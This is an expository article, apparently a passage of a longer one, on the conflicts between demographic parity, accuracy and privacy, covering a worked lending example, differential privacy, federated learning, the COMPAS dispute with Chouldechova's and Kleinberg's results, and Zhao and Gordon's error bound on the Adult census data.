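# Demographic parity, accuracy and privacy: what cannot be achieved together when data differ between groups and sites

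## Demographic parity, base rates, differential privacy and federated learning

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion that requires an automated decision rule to give positive decisions at the same rate to every group of people, such as men and women or two ethnic groups. Such systems may also need to make accurate decisions and protect the privacy of the people whose records they use. These three requirements can conflict, and the conflict grows with the differences between the groups and between the sites that hold the data.

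### One lender and two groups

Suppose a lender has 300 loan applications, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. For each applicant, the lender knows features such as income, debts and past payments, but not the label, which is whether the applicant will repay. A classifier is a rule that turns the features into a prediction, and here a positive prediction means the lender approves the loan. The error rate is the share of applicants whose prediction and label disagree, so it counts both defaulters the lender approves and repayers it refuses. The table gives invented counts for one such classifier.

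| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 120 | 40 |
| Repayers approved | 108 | 30 |
| Defaulters approved | 12 | 6 |
| Total approved | 120 | 36 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 36% |
| Error rate | 12% | 16% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. The classifier makes 40 mistakes over all 300 applicants, an error rate of 13.3%, but group A counts twice as much as group B in that figure. The joint error is the sum of the two groups' error rates, regardless of group size, and here it is 28%.

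Demographic parity requires Pr[approved | group A] = Pr[approved | group B]. The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two rates, here 24 percentage points, and α is the largest gap that a lender or regulator will allow. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists statistical parity, equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking as other names for the criterion, and proves that it is equivalent to proportional representation among the people selected. Group B makes up a third of the applicants in the table, so under parity it would make up a third of the borrowers, but it makes up only 23%.

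Some tests use a ratio instead of a difference. According to *Ethical Adversaries* (2020), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission looks for disparate impact in hiring only where one group's selection rate is at most 80% of the other's. The lender's ratio is 36/60, or 60%. The ratio can be low even when the difference is small. Approval rates of 5% and 3% differ by only two points but give the same 60% ratio.

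With perfect foresight, the lender would approve the 120 repayers in group A and the 40 in group B. It would make no mistakes, but its parity gap would be 20 percentage points, equal to the difference in base rates. To close the gap, it would have to approve people it knows will default or refuse people it knows will repay.

### Arguments for and against parity

Much of the case for parity rests on doubts about the label. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that a lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to. The data it does have may also be skewed. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, and a credit file that covers only formal institutions omits those repayments. If the measured difference between groups comes from this sort of error, a criterion that relies on the label carries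 the error into the decisions, whereas parity does not use the label.

A second argument for demographic parity applies even when the labels are accurate, because it is based on how the difference in base rates arose. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) suggests that where past mistreatment explains unequal base rates, current rates may not be the best guide and parity may be closer to fairness. The paper also warns against imposing parity without first finding out why the rates differ.

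Demographic parity is also hard to evade because it depends only on the decisions. A lender that deletes race from its data can still infer it from features such as neighbourhood, which computer scientists call redundant encodings. If approval rates differ between groups, the lender violates parity, whether or not it used race directly.

Others start from equal access to something valuable. If everyone prefers the same decision whatever their own outcome, as with college admission or release before trial, the decision rates alone show how a system distributes benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives exact conditions for a version of this that compares people who share some relevant trait. In that version, equal benefit amounts to equal decision rates if the benefit depends only on the decision, not on the person's group or outcome. Loans fit this poorly because,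 as Mitchell and colleagues note, a loan that the borrower cannot repay may damage their credit score.

In the United States, disparate-impact law has given lenders a reason to watch the gap. Under this doctrine, a policy that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate justification. The Supreme Court accepted such claims for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and for housing in 2015. For credit, regulators relied from 1977 on committee reports in which Congress had pointed to *Griggs* as a guide. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed that position in April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims, on the ground that its text lacks the effects-based language found in other statutes. Greenberg Traurig's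 *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives July 21 as the effective date and notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

On October 29, two organizations, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, sued over the CFPB's rule. Their case is about equal access. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, writing for the law center that represents them, states that lenders in 2023 still refused mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This claim is about similar applicants, so it is narrower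 than a claim about unequal approval rates. The doctrine never required parity either, since a lender could defend a gap by showing a legitimate business reason for it.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity. First, parity allows a lender to approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group. Second, parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ, although Hardt, Price and Srebro think a prediction that equals the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes parity as transparent and simple to calculate, but observes that an algorithm that responds to no data can satisfy it;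 a lottery is one example.

Hardt and colleagues took the first objection from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Cynthia Dwork and others, 2011), which describes ways to treat people badly while maintaining parity. An organization that does not understand a group may pick the wrong members of it. A hostile one may deliberately pick unqualified members and later use their failures to justify discrimination. Parity for a whole group also does not protect its subsets. For example, an advertiser could show an offer to both groups equally often but choose the people in one group who are least likely to want it.

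Critics of parity usually propose criteria that, unlike parity, use the label. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates (the share of repayers approved) and equal false positive rates (the share of defaulters approved) in every group. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. Calibration within groups requires that, among people in any group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% are positive. In the table the true positive rates are 90% and 75% and the false positive rates are 15% and 10%, so the lender fails both equalized odds and equal opportunity, while the perfect classifier satisfies both.

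Hardt and colleagues measured what these choices cost a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial categories. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed that lending is profitable when at least 82% of borrowers do not default. They then calculated the most profitable score cutoffs under each criterion. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single cutoff, Black applicants who would not have defaulted had much more difficulty qualifying than such applicants in other groups, and under parity the reverse was true. Both "profit" and "would not have defaulted" are based on the default records, so a reader who distrusts those records can accept these figures and still prefer parity.

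### Differential privacy

The lender's records are sensitive, and anything it computes from them may reveal something about the people in them. Differential privacy limits how much. Let M be a randomized algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

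In words, no single record can make any result much more likely than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose the lender wants to publish how many applicants in group B repaid, and the true number is 40. If it published the exact count, anyone who already knew the repayment histories of 99 of the group's 100 applicants could work out the last person's by subtraction. The lender therefore adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. One record can change the count by at most 1, so a distribution of width 1/ε satisfies the inequality with δ = 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy.

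With ε = 0.5 the width is 2, and the published figure differs from the true count by 2 on average. The probability density of the lender publishing 43 is 0.056 if the true count is 40, and 0.034 if one repayer's record is missing and the count is 39. The ratio of these densities is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the highest ratio any published figure could give. An observer therefore learns a little about whether that person's record is included, up to a known limit.

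A smaller ε gives a stricter limit and more noise. At ε = 0.1 the factor falls to 1.11 and the average error rises to 10, a quarter of the true count; at ε = 5 the count is almost exact but the factor is 148. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so an error of 2 matters for 40 people but hardly at all for 4,000. δ is an allowance for outcomes that break the limit. An algorithm that publishes each person's full record with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0, so practitioners set δ far below one divided by the number of people.

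It also matters who adds the noise. Dwork and Roth (2014) note in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, that most of the literature considers a single, static database. In that setting, a trusted central holder sees every raw record and adds noise once, to the result. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this central model alongside local and distributed ones, which require less trust. If ten branches do not trust head office, each can add noise to its own count before sending it. Every branch must then add the full amount, so the standard deviation of the noise in the total grows by a factor of √10, from about 2.8 to 8.9 at ε = 0.5. Distributed schemes can recover much of the lost accuracy with cryptography that shows head office only the sum.

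The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed differential privacy. NIST, the US standards institute, finalized guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees in March 2025, partly because a vendor might promise that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the data. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee, whose strength depends on ε and δ.

### Federated learning

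Often no single organization holds all the data. Federated learning trains one model on records that stay at several sites, called clients, which may be banks, hospitals or phones. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, describe the usual procedure, federated averaging, which repeats three steps until the model stops improving:

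1. A central server sends the current model to a selection of clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back the changed parameters.
3. The server averages what it receives, usually weighting each client by its share of the records, and the average becomes the new model.

If a bank with 8,000 records returns 1.0 for a parameter and a bank with 2,000 records returns 2.0, the server sets the parameter to 1.2. Large clients dominate the average, so the model may perform badly for a small client.

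Keeping records at the site does not guarantee privacy, because the parameters that leave the site are computed from the records and carry information about them. Chen and colleagues cite an attack that rebuilt other clients' training images almost pixel for pixel from the updates those clients had sent. Weaker attacks only determine whether a particular record was used in training, but if the model concerns a disease, that alone can reveal a patient's condition. Encryption can hide each client's update from the server, but it does not limit what the finished model reveals about the records. Adding the noise that differential privacy requires does limit this.

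Clients' data usually differ, which researchers call data heterogeneity. The mix of groups can vary, with one bank serving mostly group A and another mostly group B. Base rates can vary, with members of group B repaying at 40% in one city and 70% in another. Features can vary too, as when incomes are higher at one site. Clients also hold different amounts of data, and some drop out of training when a device shuts down or a connection fails, which leaves the people they serve underrepresented. Because of these differences, parity in a federated system can mean local parity, which holds within each client's population, or global parity, which holds over all clients' populations pooled.

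### Three kinds of claim about conflict

Papers on these conflicts make claims of different strength, often in similar words. A logical impossibility is a proof that no classifier can meet certain conditions together. For example, the lender with perfect foresight approves each group at its base rate, so if base rates differ, its parity gap cannot be zero. Better data or methods cannot change this. But the proof covers only the exact conditions it states, so a lender who would accept a gap of five points, or a few errors, needs a more quantitative result.

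A lower bound on error is a figure that no classifier meeting the requirement can get below on a stated distribution of people. The natural benchmark is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest error any method could reach on that distribution. It usually still makes mistakes, because two applicants with identical features can behave differently. The fair Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest error among classifiers whose parity gap is at most α. The difference between the two error rates is the smallest increase in error needed to meet the parity requirement on that distribution. A correct bound has no practical effect if it only rules out error rates under 2% when no classifier using the same features can get below 15%.

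An observed loss is the drop in accuracy or profit measured with one method on one dataset. The 30.2% of profit that Hardt and colleagues' lender gave up under parity is an example, though it is firmer than a result from a single training run because they chose the best cutoffs available. It would still change with another year's scores or a different break-even rate. Experiments can also overstate the loss from parity if the training method is poor, or suggest there is none if the groups in the dataset hardly differ.

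## The COMPAS dispute: fairness criteria that conflict when base rates differ

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants, and its maker, Northpointe, rejected the finding. The two sides judged the score by different criteria, and researchers soon proved that no useful but imperfect score can meet both when the groups' base rates differ. Demographic parity conflicts with each side's criterion for much the same reason.

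### What ProPublica measured and how Northpointe replied

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014. Reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, so a positive prediction here harms the person, unlike a loan approval.

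In the table, the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were labeled low-risk. Predictive value is the share of people labeled higher-risk who went on to reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 1,369 | 505 |
| Others with a higher-risk label | 805 | 349 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
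| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| All with a higher-risk label | 58.8% | 34.8% |

ProPublica's main evidence was a difference in false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk.

Northpointe, later renamed equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the difference in base rates. It preferred predictive value, which was similar for the two groups. The higher-risk label was correct for 63% of the black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants.

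ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender. It also cited the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate and does not depend on the base rate. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so a higher-risk label was stronger evidence that a white defendant would reoffend.

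Neither side argued for demographic parity, although the parity gap was 24 percentage points.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides' figures could be right. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. Among all members of the group, the share who reoffend and have a high-risk label is p(1 − FNR), and the share who have the label but do not reoffend is (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of predictive value, these two shares are in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV. Solving for the false positive rate gives

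FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups. Take 1,000 people from a group with a base rate of 51%. Of the 510 who reoffend, the score flags 65%, or about 331. A predictive value of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three right ones, so the score also flags 221 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 45.1%. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 39%, the same calculation gives 169 wrong flags among the 610 people who do not reoffend, or 27.7%.

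A designer can shift this difference to another measure but cannot remove it. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 27.7% while keeping predictive value at 0.6, the score would have to miss 60% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If both groups had a false positive rate of 27.7% and a false negative rate of 35%, a high-risk label would be right 71% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

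The identity also weakens ProPublica's argument from likelihood ratios. Rearranged, it gives the odds of reoffending after a high-risk label as the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If two groups have equal predictive value and unequal base rates, the group with the higher base rate must therefore have the lower likelihood ratio, which is the pattern ProPublica found.

But the identity proves only that some imbalance must exist, not how large it is or which error rate it affects, so it does not excuse the whole disparity in the table. The gap in false positive rates is 17 points in the worked example. In Broward County it was 21 points, and the false negative rates differed by 20. A stricter cutoff does not remove the imbalance, which Chouldechova found was substantial even when only scores above 7 counted as high risk. ProPublica found that, at that cutoff, black defendants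 who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be labeled high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

Chouldechova also calculated how the imbalance could affect sentences. If every high-risk defendant received the same extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants who do not reoffend would be the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were 12 months, the Broward County rates would give a difference of about two and a half months.

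The base rates themselves are open to doubt. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in ProPublica's two-year data. ProPublica's own check of 400 cases found that 3.75% of the matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. Better record-keeping would not solve a further measurement problem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a group that police are more likely to arrest after a crime will look more criminal in the data, whatever its true rate of offending. The identity holds for any base rates, but a reader who thinks the recorded difference is partly a product of policing has less reason to accept unequal error rates as unavoidable.

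### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in either group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups.
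- Balance for the negative class: people who are truly negative have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if the available data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

The proof uses only average scores. Let x be the average score of positive people and y the average score of negative people. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this average equal to p, so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x were less than 1, p/(1 − p) would equal y/(1 − x). That ratio is the same for both groups, so their base rates would be equal. If the base rates differ, x must therefore be 1 and y must be 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

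### Parity against calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues did not include demographic parity among their conditions and thought it often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment. It also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Within each group, the average of a calibrated score equals the base rate. For example, if 10 people score 0.7 and 10 score 0.3, then 7 of the first set and 3 of the second are positive, so the average score and the base rate are both 0.5. Demographic parity for a score requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and hence the same average. A score can therefore satisfy both calibration and demographic parity only if the base rates are equal.

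Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this result holds even when prediction is perfect, as the example of the lender with perfect foresight showed.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a version for criteria that hold only approximately. A group's calibration error is its base rate minus its average score, so the difference between two groups' base rates is at most the difference between their average scores plus the difference between their calibration errors. If the base rates differ by 12 points and the average scores by 5, the calibration errors must differ by at least 7.

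The conflict is about scores and does not necessarily extend to the decisions people make with them. A lender can keep calibrated scores and still satisfy demographic parity, approving both groups at the same rate, by setting a different cutoff for each, as the lender in Hardt and colleagues' credit data did. A score between the two cutoffs then leads to approval in one group and refusal in the other.

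For a yes-or-no label, the equivalent of calibration is that people with the same label are equally likely to be positive in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of the positive shares among its high-risk and low-risk members, weighted by the proportion of the group with each label. If these shares and proportions are equal across groups, so are the base rates.

### Parity against equalized odds

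Let TPR be the true positive rate, which is 1 − FNR. A group's rate of positive predictions is FPR + p(TPR − FPR). Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups, so when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's, only the base rates differ:

parity gap = |p₁ − p₂| · |TPR − FPR|.

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the classifier gives positive predictions to truly positive and truly negative people at the same rate, so its predictions carry no information about the outcome.

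If the lender with 300 applicants matched group A's true and false positive rates (90% and 15%) in group B, it would satisfy equalized odds and approve 60% of group A and 45% of group B. The 15-point gap is the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.75, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

Matsui Smola and Smola also derive a minimum error rate for a decision rule that satisfies equalized odds and has only a small parity gap. The minimum is the smaller of p and 1 − p, multiplied by 1 − (parity gap)/(base-rate gap), where p is now the base rate of both groups together. For the lender, 53.3% of all applicants would repay, so the smaller number is 46.7%. The error rate would be at least 35% with a parity gap of 5 points and at least 46.7% with no parity gap, the same as if the lender approved everyone. Parity without equalized odds also sets a minimum error when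 base rates differ, but a lower one.

### The Pokémon Theorem

Each of these results rules out a particular combination of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data have different distributions and every criterion on a finite list is satisfied, some other criterion is always violated. A criterion here compares the two groups' averages of some function of people's data. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people who get a positive prediction and 0 for everyone else.

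The proof represents the difference between the groups' distributions as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion is satisfied when the arrow is at right angles to its direction. If the arrow is at right angles to every direction on the list but has nonzero length, its own direction is another criterion, which the groups fail. For example, two groups may have the same average income but different spreads. Even if they also satisfied an added criterion for spread, they could still differ in their share of very low incomes. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal.

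Its practical force is limited. If people's data can take only a fixed number of values, a finite list is enough to establish that the distributions are equal. More importantly, a difference in the data is not necessarily unjust, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether it matters depends on the application. A lender, for example, may have no reason to care that two groups differ in some complicated function of age and income.

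Their experiments also suggest that a short list of well-chosen criteria can cover most of the squared difference between groups. Covering 90% of it took 2 criteria for COMPAS, 12 for the Adult census income data and 30 for Californian income data.

For the conflict with parity, the more useful result is their frontier between fairness and predictive signal. For a yes-or-no decision, the signal in a group is the absolute difference between its true and false positive rates, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. The frontier is

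signal ≤ (parity gap + odds gap) / base-rate gap,

where the odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. A larger difference in base rates therefore requires more unfairness for the same signal.

By ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS labels had a signal of 0.27 for black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants. With a base-rate gap of 12 points, a signal of 0.29 requires the parity gap and odds gap to add up to at least 3.5 points, and for COMPAS they added up to 45 points.

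Matsui Smola and Smola show how to reach the frontier with randomized cutoffs that differ between the groups. On the COMPAS data, their best rule with exactly equal odds had a signal of 0.31 in both groups. No cutoff rule achieved a higher signal for the harder-to-predict group, so only the other group's predictions got worse. On people whose data had not been used to set the cutoffs, the unfairness was nearly twice the minimum, but the sample was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

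Most of the disparity in the COMPAS labels could therefore have been removed without reducing their accuracy. However, the cutoffs would then depend on race, and a high-risk label would no longer have the same predictive value for both groups.

### How far approximate criteria can be met together

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality, but Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners are usually content with approximate equality. Allowing a tolerance of 5 points, they found that a classifier could often have similar false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values in both groups when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

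Their only exact formula uses accuracy in place of predictive value. With a tolerance γ and a base-rate gap d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that meet the three criteria is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². A 5-point tolerance gives 75% when the base rates differ by 20 points and 97% when they differ by 12. This reply is weaker than it looks, because these three criteria can all be met exactly even when base rates differ. A classifier with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups is 80% accurate in each, whatever the base rates.

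When the criterion was predictive value, as in the COMPAS dispute, Bell and colleagues had no formula for the solutions, so they counted them by computer, with every rate rounded to a whole percentage. They found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. They found more solutions when base rates were close to 50% and when predictive value was high.

They then tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, using five real datasets. For each combination, they looked for a set of people whose selection would approximately satisfy all three criteria, with a predictive value of up to 70%. They found one for all but 3 combinations, after trying sets of different sizes. One of the 3 was a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students. A commuting-time outcome with a 21-point gap between racial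 groups did have solutions, since its base rates were between 49% and 69%.

These tests used the true outcomes to select people, so they show only that a fair selection is mathematically possible. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find one from the available features.

The approximate version of the Kleinberg theorem is consistent with their findings. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if a calibrated score's class averages differ between groups by at most 5 points and base rates differ by 12 points, the average distance between score and outcome can be at most 0.42. This requirement is mild, because giving everyone their group's base rate as a score yields an average distance of about 0.5. With a 1-point tolerance, the limit falls to 0.08, which requires near-perfect prediction.

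The Broward County base rates also allow an approximate solution. Suppose the predictive values are 65% for black and 60% for white defendants, and the false negative rates are 50% and 45%. Chouldechova's identity then gives false positive rates of 28% and 23%, so all three criteria hold within 5 points. The parity gap is also only 3.5 points, since 39% of black and 36% of white defendants are labelled high risk. But the 12-point difference in base rates now appears among defendants labelled low risk, where 42% of black and 27% of white defendants reoffend. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same low-risk label differently by race.

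## The Adult income data: a lower bound on error under parity

When base rates differ, demographic parity alone forces a classifier to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that such a classifier's joint error is at least the difference between the two groups' base rates. They tested the result on Adult, a widely used dataset from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rate is 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under parity between the sexes the joint error must be at least 19.7%.

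### The theorem and its proof

Let p₁ and p₂ be the groups' base rates, r₁ and r₂ their rates of positive predictions, and e₁ and e₂ their error rates. The theorem states that if r₁ = r₂, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The proof starts with a single group. Let f be the share of the group that wrongly gets a positive prediction and m the share that wrongly gets a negative one, so the error rate is e = f + m. Wrong positives push the rate of positive predictions above the base rate and wrong negatives pull it below, so r − p = f − m. Neither f nor m can be negative, so the difference between them is never larger than their sum, and

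|r − p| ≤ e.

For example, if 31% of men earn the higher income and a classifier predicts it for 20% of men, the classifier must be wrong about at least 11% of men.

The rest of the proof uses the triangle inequality: a direct route between two points is never longer than a route through other points. Going from p₁ to p₂ by way of r₁ and r₂ gives

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ |p₁ − r₁| + |r₁ − r₂| + |r₂ − p₂|.

Under parity the middle term is zero. The first term is at most e₁ and the last is at most e₂, which proves the theorem.

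The bound does not depend on the features, the model, the training method or the amount of data, and it applies equally to human decisions. The two error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap, so one of them must be at least half the gap. On Adult, a classifier that satisfies parity must therefore misclassify at least 9.85% of men or at least 9.85% of women.

If the rates of positive predictions are only roughly equal, the middle term stays in the inequality:

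e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − |r₁ − r₂|.

Each percentage point of parity gap that a regulator tolerates lowers the bound by one percentage point. The bound is zero when the parity gap equals the base-rate gap, which is consistent with a perfect classifier having exactly that parity gap.

### The lowest possible error on Adult

Zhao and Gordon's theorem concerns the joint error, but most published accuracy figures are for everyone together. The same proof yields a bound on this overall error. Men are 67.3% of the people in Adult. If both sexes get positive predictions at the rate r, the overall error is at least

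0.673 · |0.310 − r| + 0.327 · |0.113 − r|.

Between the two base rates, raising r by one point reduces men's contribution to the overall error by 0.673 points and increases women's by 0.327 points. The overall error is therefore lowest when r equals the men's base rate of 31.0%, where it is 0.327 × 19.7%, or 6.4%. For any two groups, the minimum is the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the base-rate gap.

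The table gives the lowest possible errors at three common rates.

| Positive rate for both sexes | Men's error | Women's error | Joint error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.0% (men's base rate) | 0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| 21.15% (midpoint) | 9.85% | 9.85% | 19.7% | 9.85% |
| 11.3% (women's base rate) | 19.7% | 0% | 19.7% | 13.3% |

The joint error is the same in every row, so the choice of rate only changes how the errors are divided between men and women. Overall error is lowest when all the errors fall on women. A population of 10,000 would include 3,270 women, about 370 of whom earn the higher income. At the men's rate, the classifier predicts a high income for 1,014 women, so it is wrong about at least 644. Whether those women lose or gain depends on how the predictions are used. A lender might offer them larger loans than they can repay, while a shop might only send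 them advertisements for expensive watches.

The overall error can also be low when the error in a small group is large. If women were only 5% of the population, the minimum overall error would fall to 1%, but the joint error would still be at least 19.7%.

### When a classifier can reach the bound

A bound is tight if some classifier reaches it. It follows from the proof that a classifier does so when its common rate of positive predictions lies between the two base rates and its mistakes within each group are either all false positives or all false negatives. Zhao and Gordon give the extreme case, in which group and label coincide. If every man earned the higher income and no woman did, the base-rate gap would be 100 points. A classifier that predicted a high income for everyone would satisfy parity but be wrong about every woman and no man, so its joint error would be 100%, which equals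 the bound.

A classifier can reach the 19.7% bound on joint error without predicting every income correctly. If it gives positive predictions to 20% of each sex in Adult, it reaches the bound when all the men it selects are high earners and the women it selects include every high-earning woman. It can miss the remaining high-earning men, who make up 11% of all men. The 6.4% minimum for overall error is harder to reach because the classifier must be right about every man.

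*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2022), the longer journal version, assumes access to the Bayes-optimal classifiers and constructs a randomized classifier that satisfies parity with the lowest possible error. Randomness helps when the starting classifier is perfect. Switching a random 22% of women's negative predictions to positive would raise the women's rate from 11.3% to 31.0%, and the switched predictions would be the only errors. The paper also extends the bound to more than two groups, where no formula gives the answer but a computer can find it efficiently by solving a linear program.

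### Training against an adversary

Zhao and Gordon developed the theorem to study a popular way of training for parity. A neural network first turns a person's features into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then predicts income from that list. A second network, the adversary, predicts the person's sex from the representation. Training adjusts the first network to predict income well and to make the adversary fail. If the representation contains no information about sex, every classifier that uses only the representation satisfies parity, so a data holder could share it without checking each recipient's classifier for parity.

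If a representation hides sex, no recipient can use it to predict income well for both sexes. The distance between the two groups' representations, measured by total variation, is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any one event. A positive prediction is one such event, so the parity gap is at most this distance. The joint error is therefore at least the base-rate gap minus the distance. This lower bound applies to every recipient and rises as the representation hides sex better.

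Zhao and Gordon trained on 30,162 people from Adult and tested on another 15,060, describing each person by 114 attributes. The main network had three hidden layers, and the adversary took the last one as input. They varied only the adversary's weight in training, using four values. The table's last column is the base-rate gap of 19.7 points minus the measured parity gap.

| Weight of adversary | Parity gap (points) | Overall error | Joint error | Lower bound on joint error |
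|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 16.9% |

Without an adversary, the network's parity gap was nearly as large as the perfect classifier's, so the bound required almost no error. The network still had a joint error of 27.5%, because census attributes do not determine income. An adversary weight of 0.1 left the gap unchanged and the error slightly higher, though the increase could be chance because the results include no measure of variation between runs.

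At a weight of 1, the parity gap fell by two-fifths and overall error rose by half a percentage point. A weight of 5 gave the best trade-off, removing 83% of the original parity gap while raising overall error by 0.9 points, from 15.7% to 16.6%. The bound on joint error rose by almost 16 points between the first row and this one, but joint error itself rose by only 2.

At a weight of 50, the parity gap shrank by a further 0.4 points and the overall error jumped to 20.1%. The theorem does not explain this jump, since the bound rose by only 0.4 points while the joint error rose by 6.5. A likelier cause is that training the network so strongly to hide sex also removed information about income. Predicting a low income for everyone would satisfy parity exactly and be wrong about 24.6% of people. The error was 8.9 points lower than that for the network without an adversary, but only 4.5 points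 lower for the network with the strongest adversary.

Using a different method, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) also finds that much of the gap on Adult can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Halving the violation of parity reduced accuracy by about 2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the methods start from different classifiers.

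Zhao and Gordon also hoped that hiding sex would bring the groups' error rates closer together. They proved that the difference between the two error rates is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the noise in both groups, meaning the errors that even the best rule for each group would make;
- the distance between the groups' features;
- the disagreement between the best rule for men and the best rule for women.

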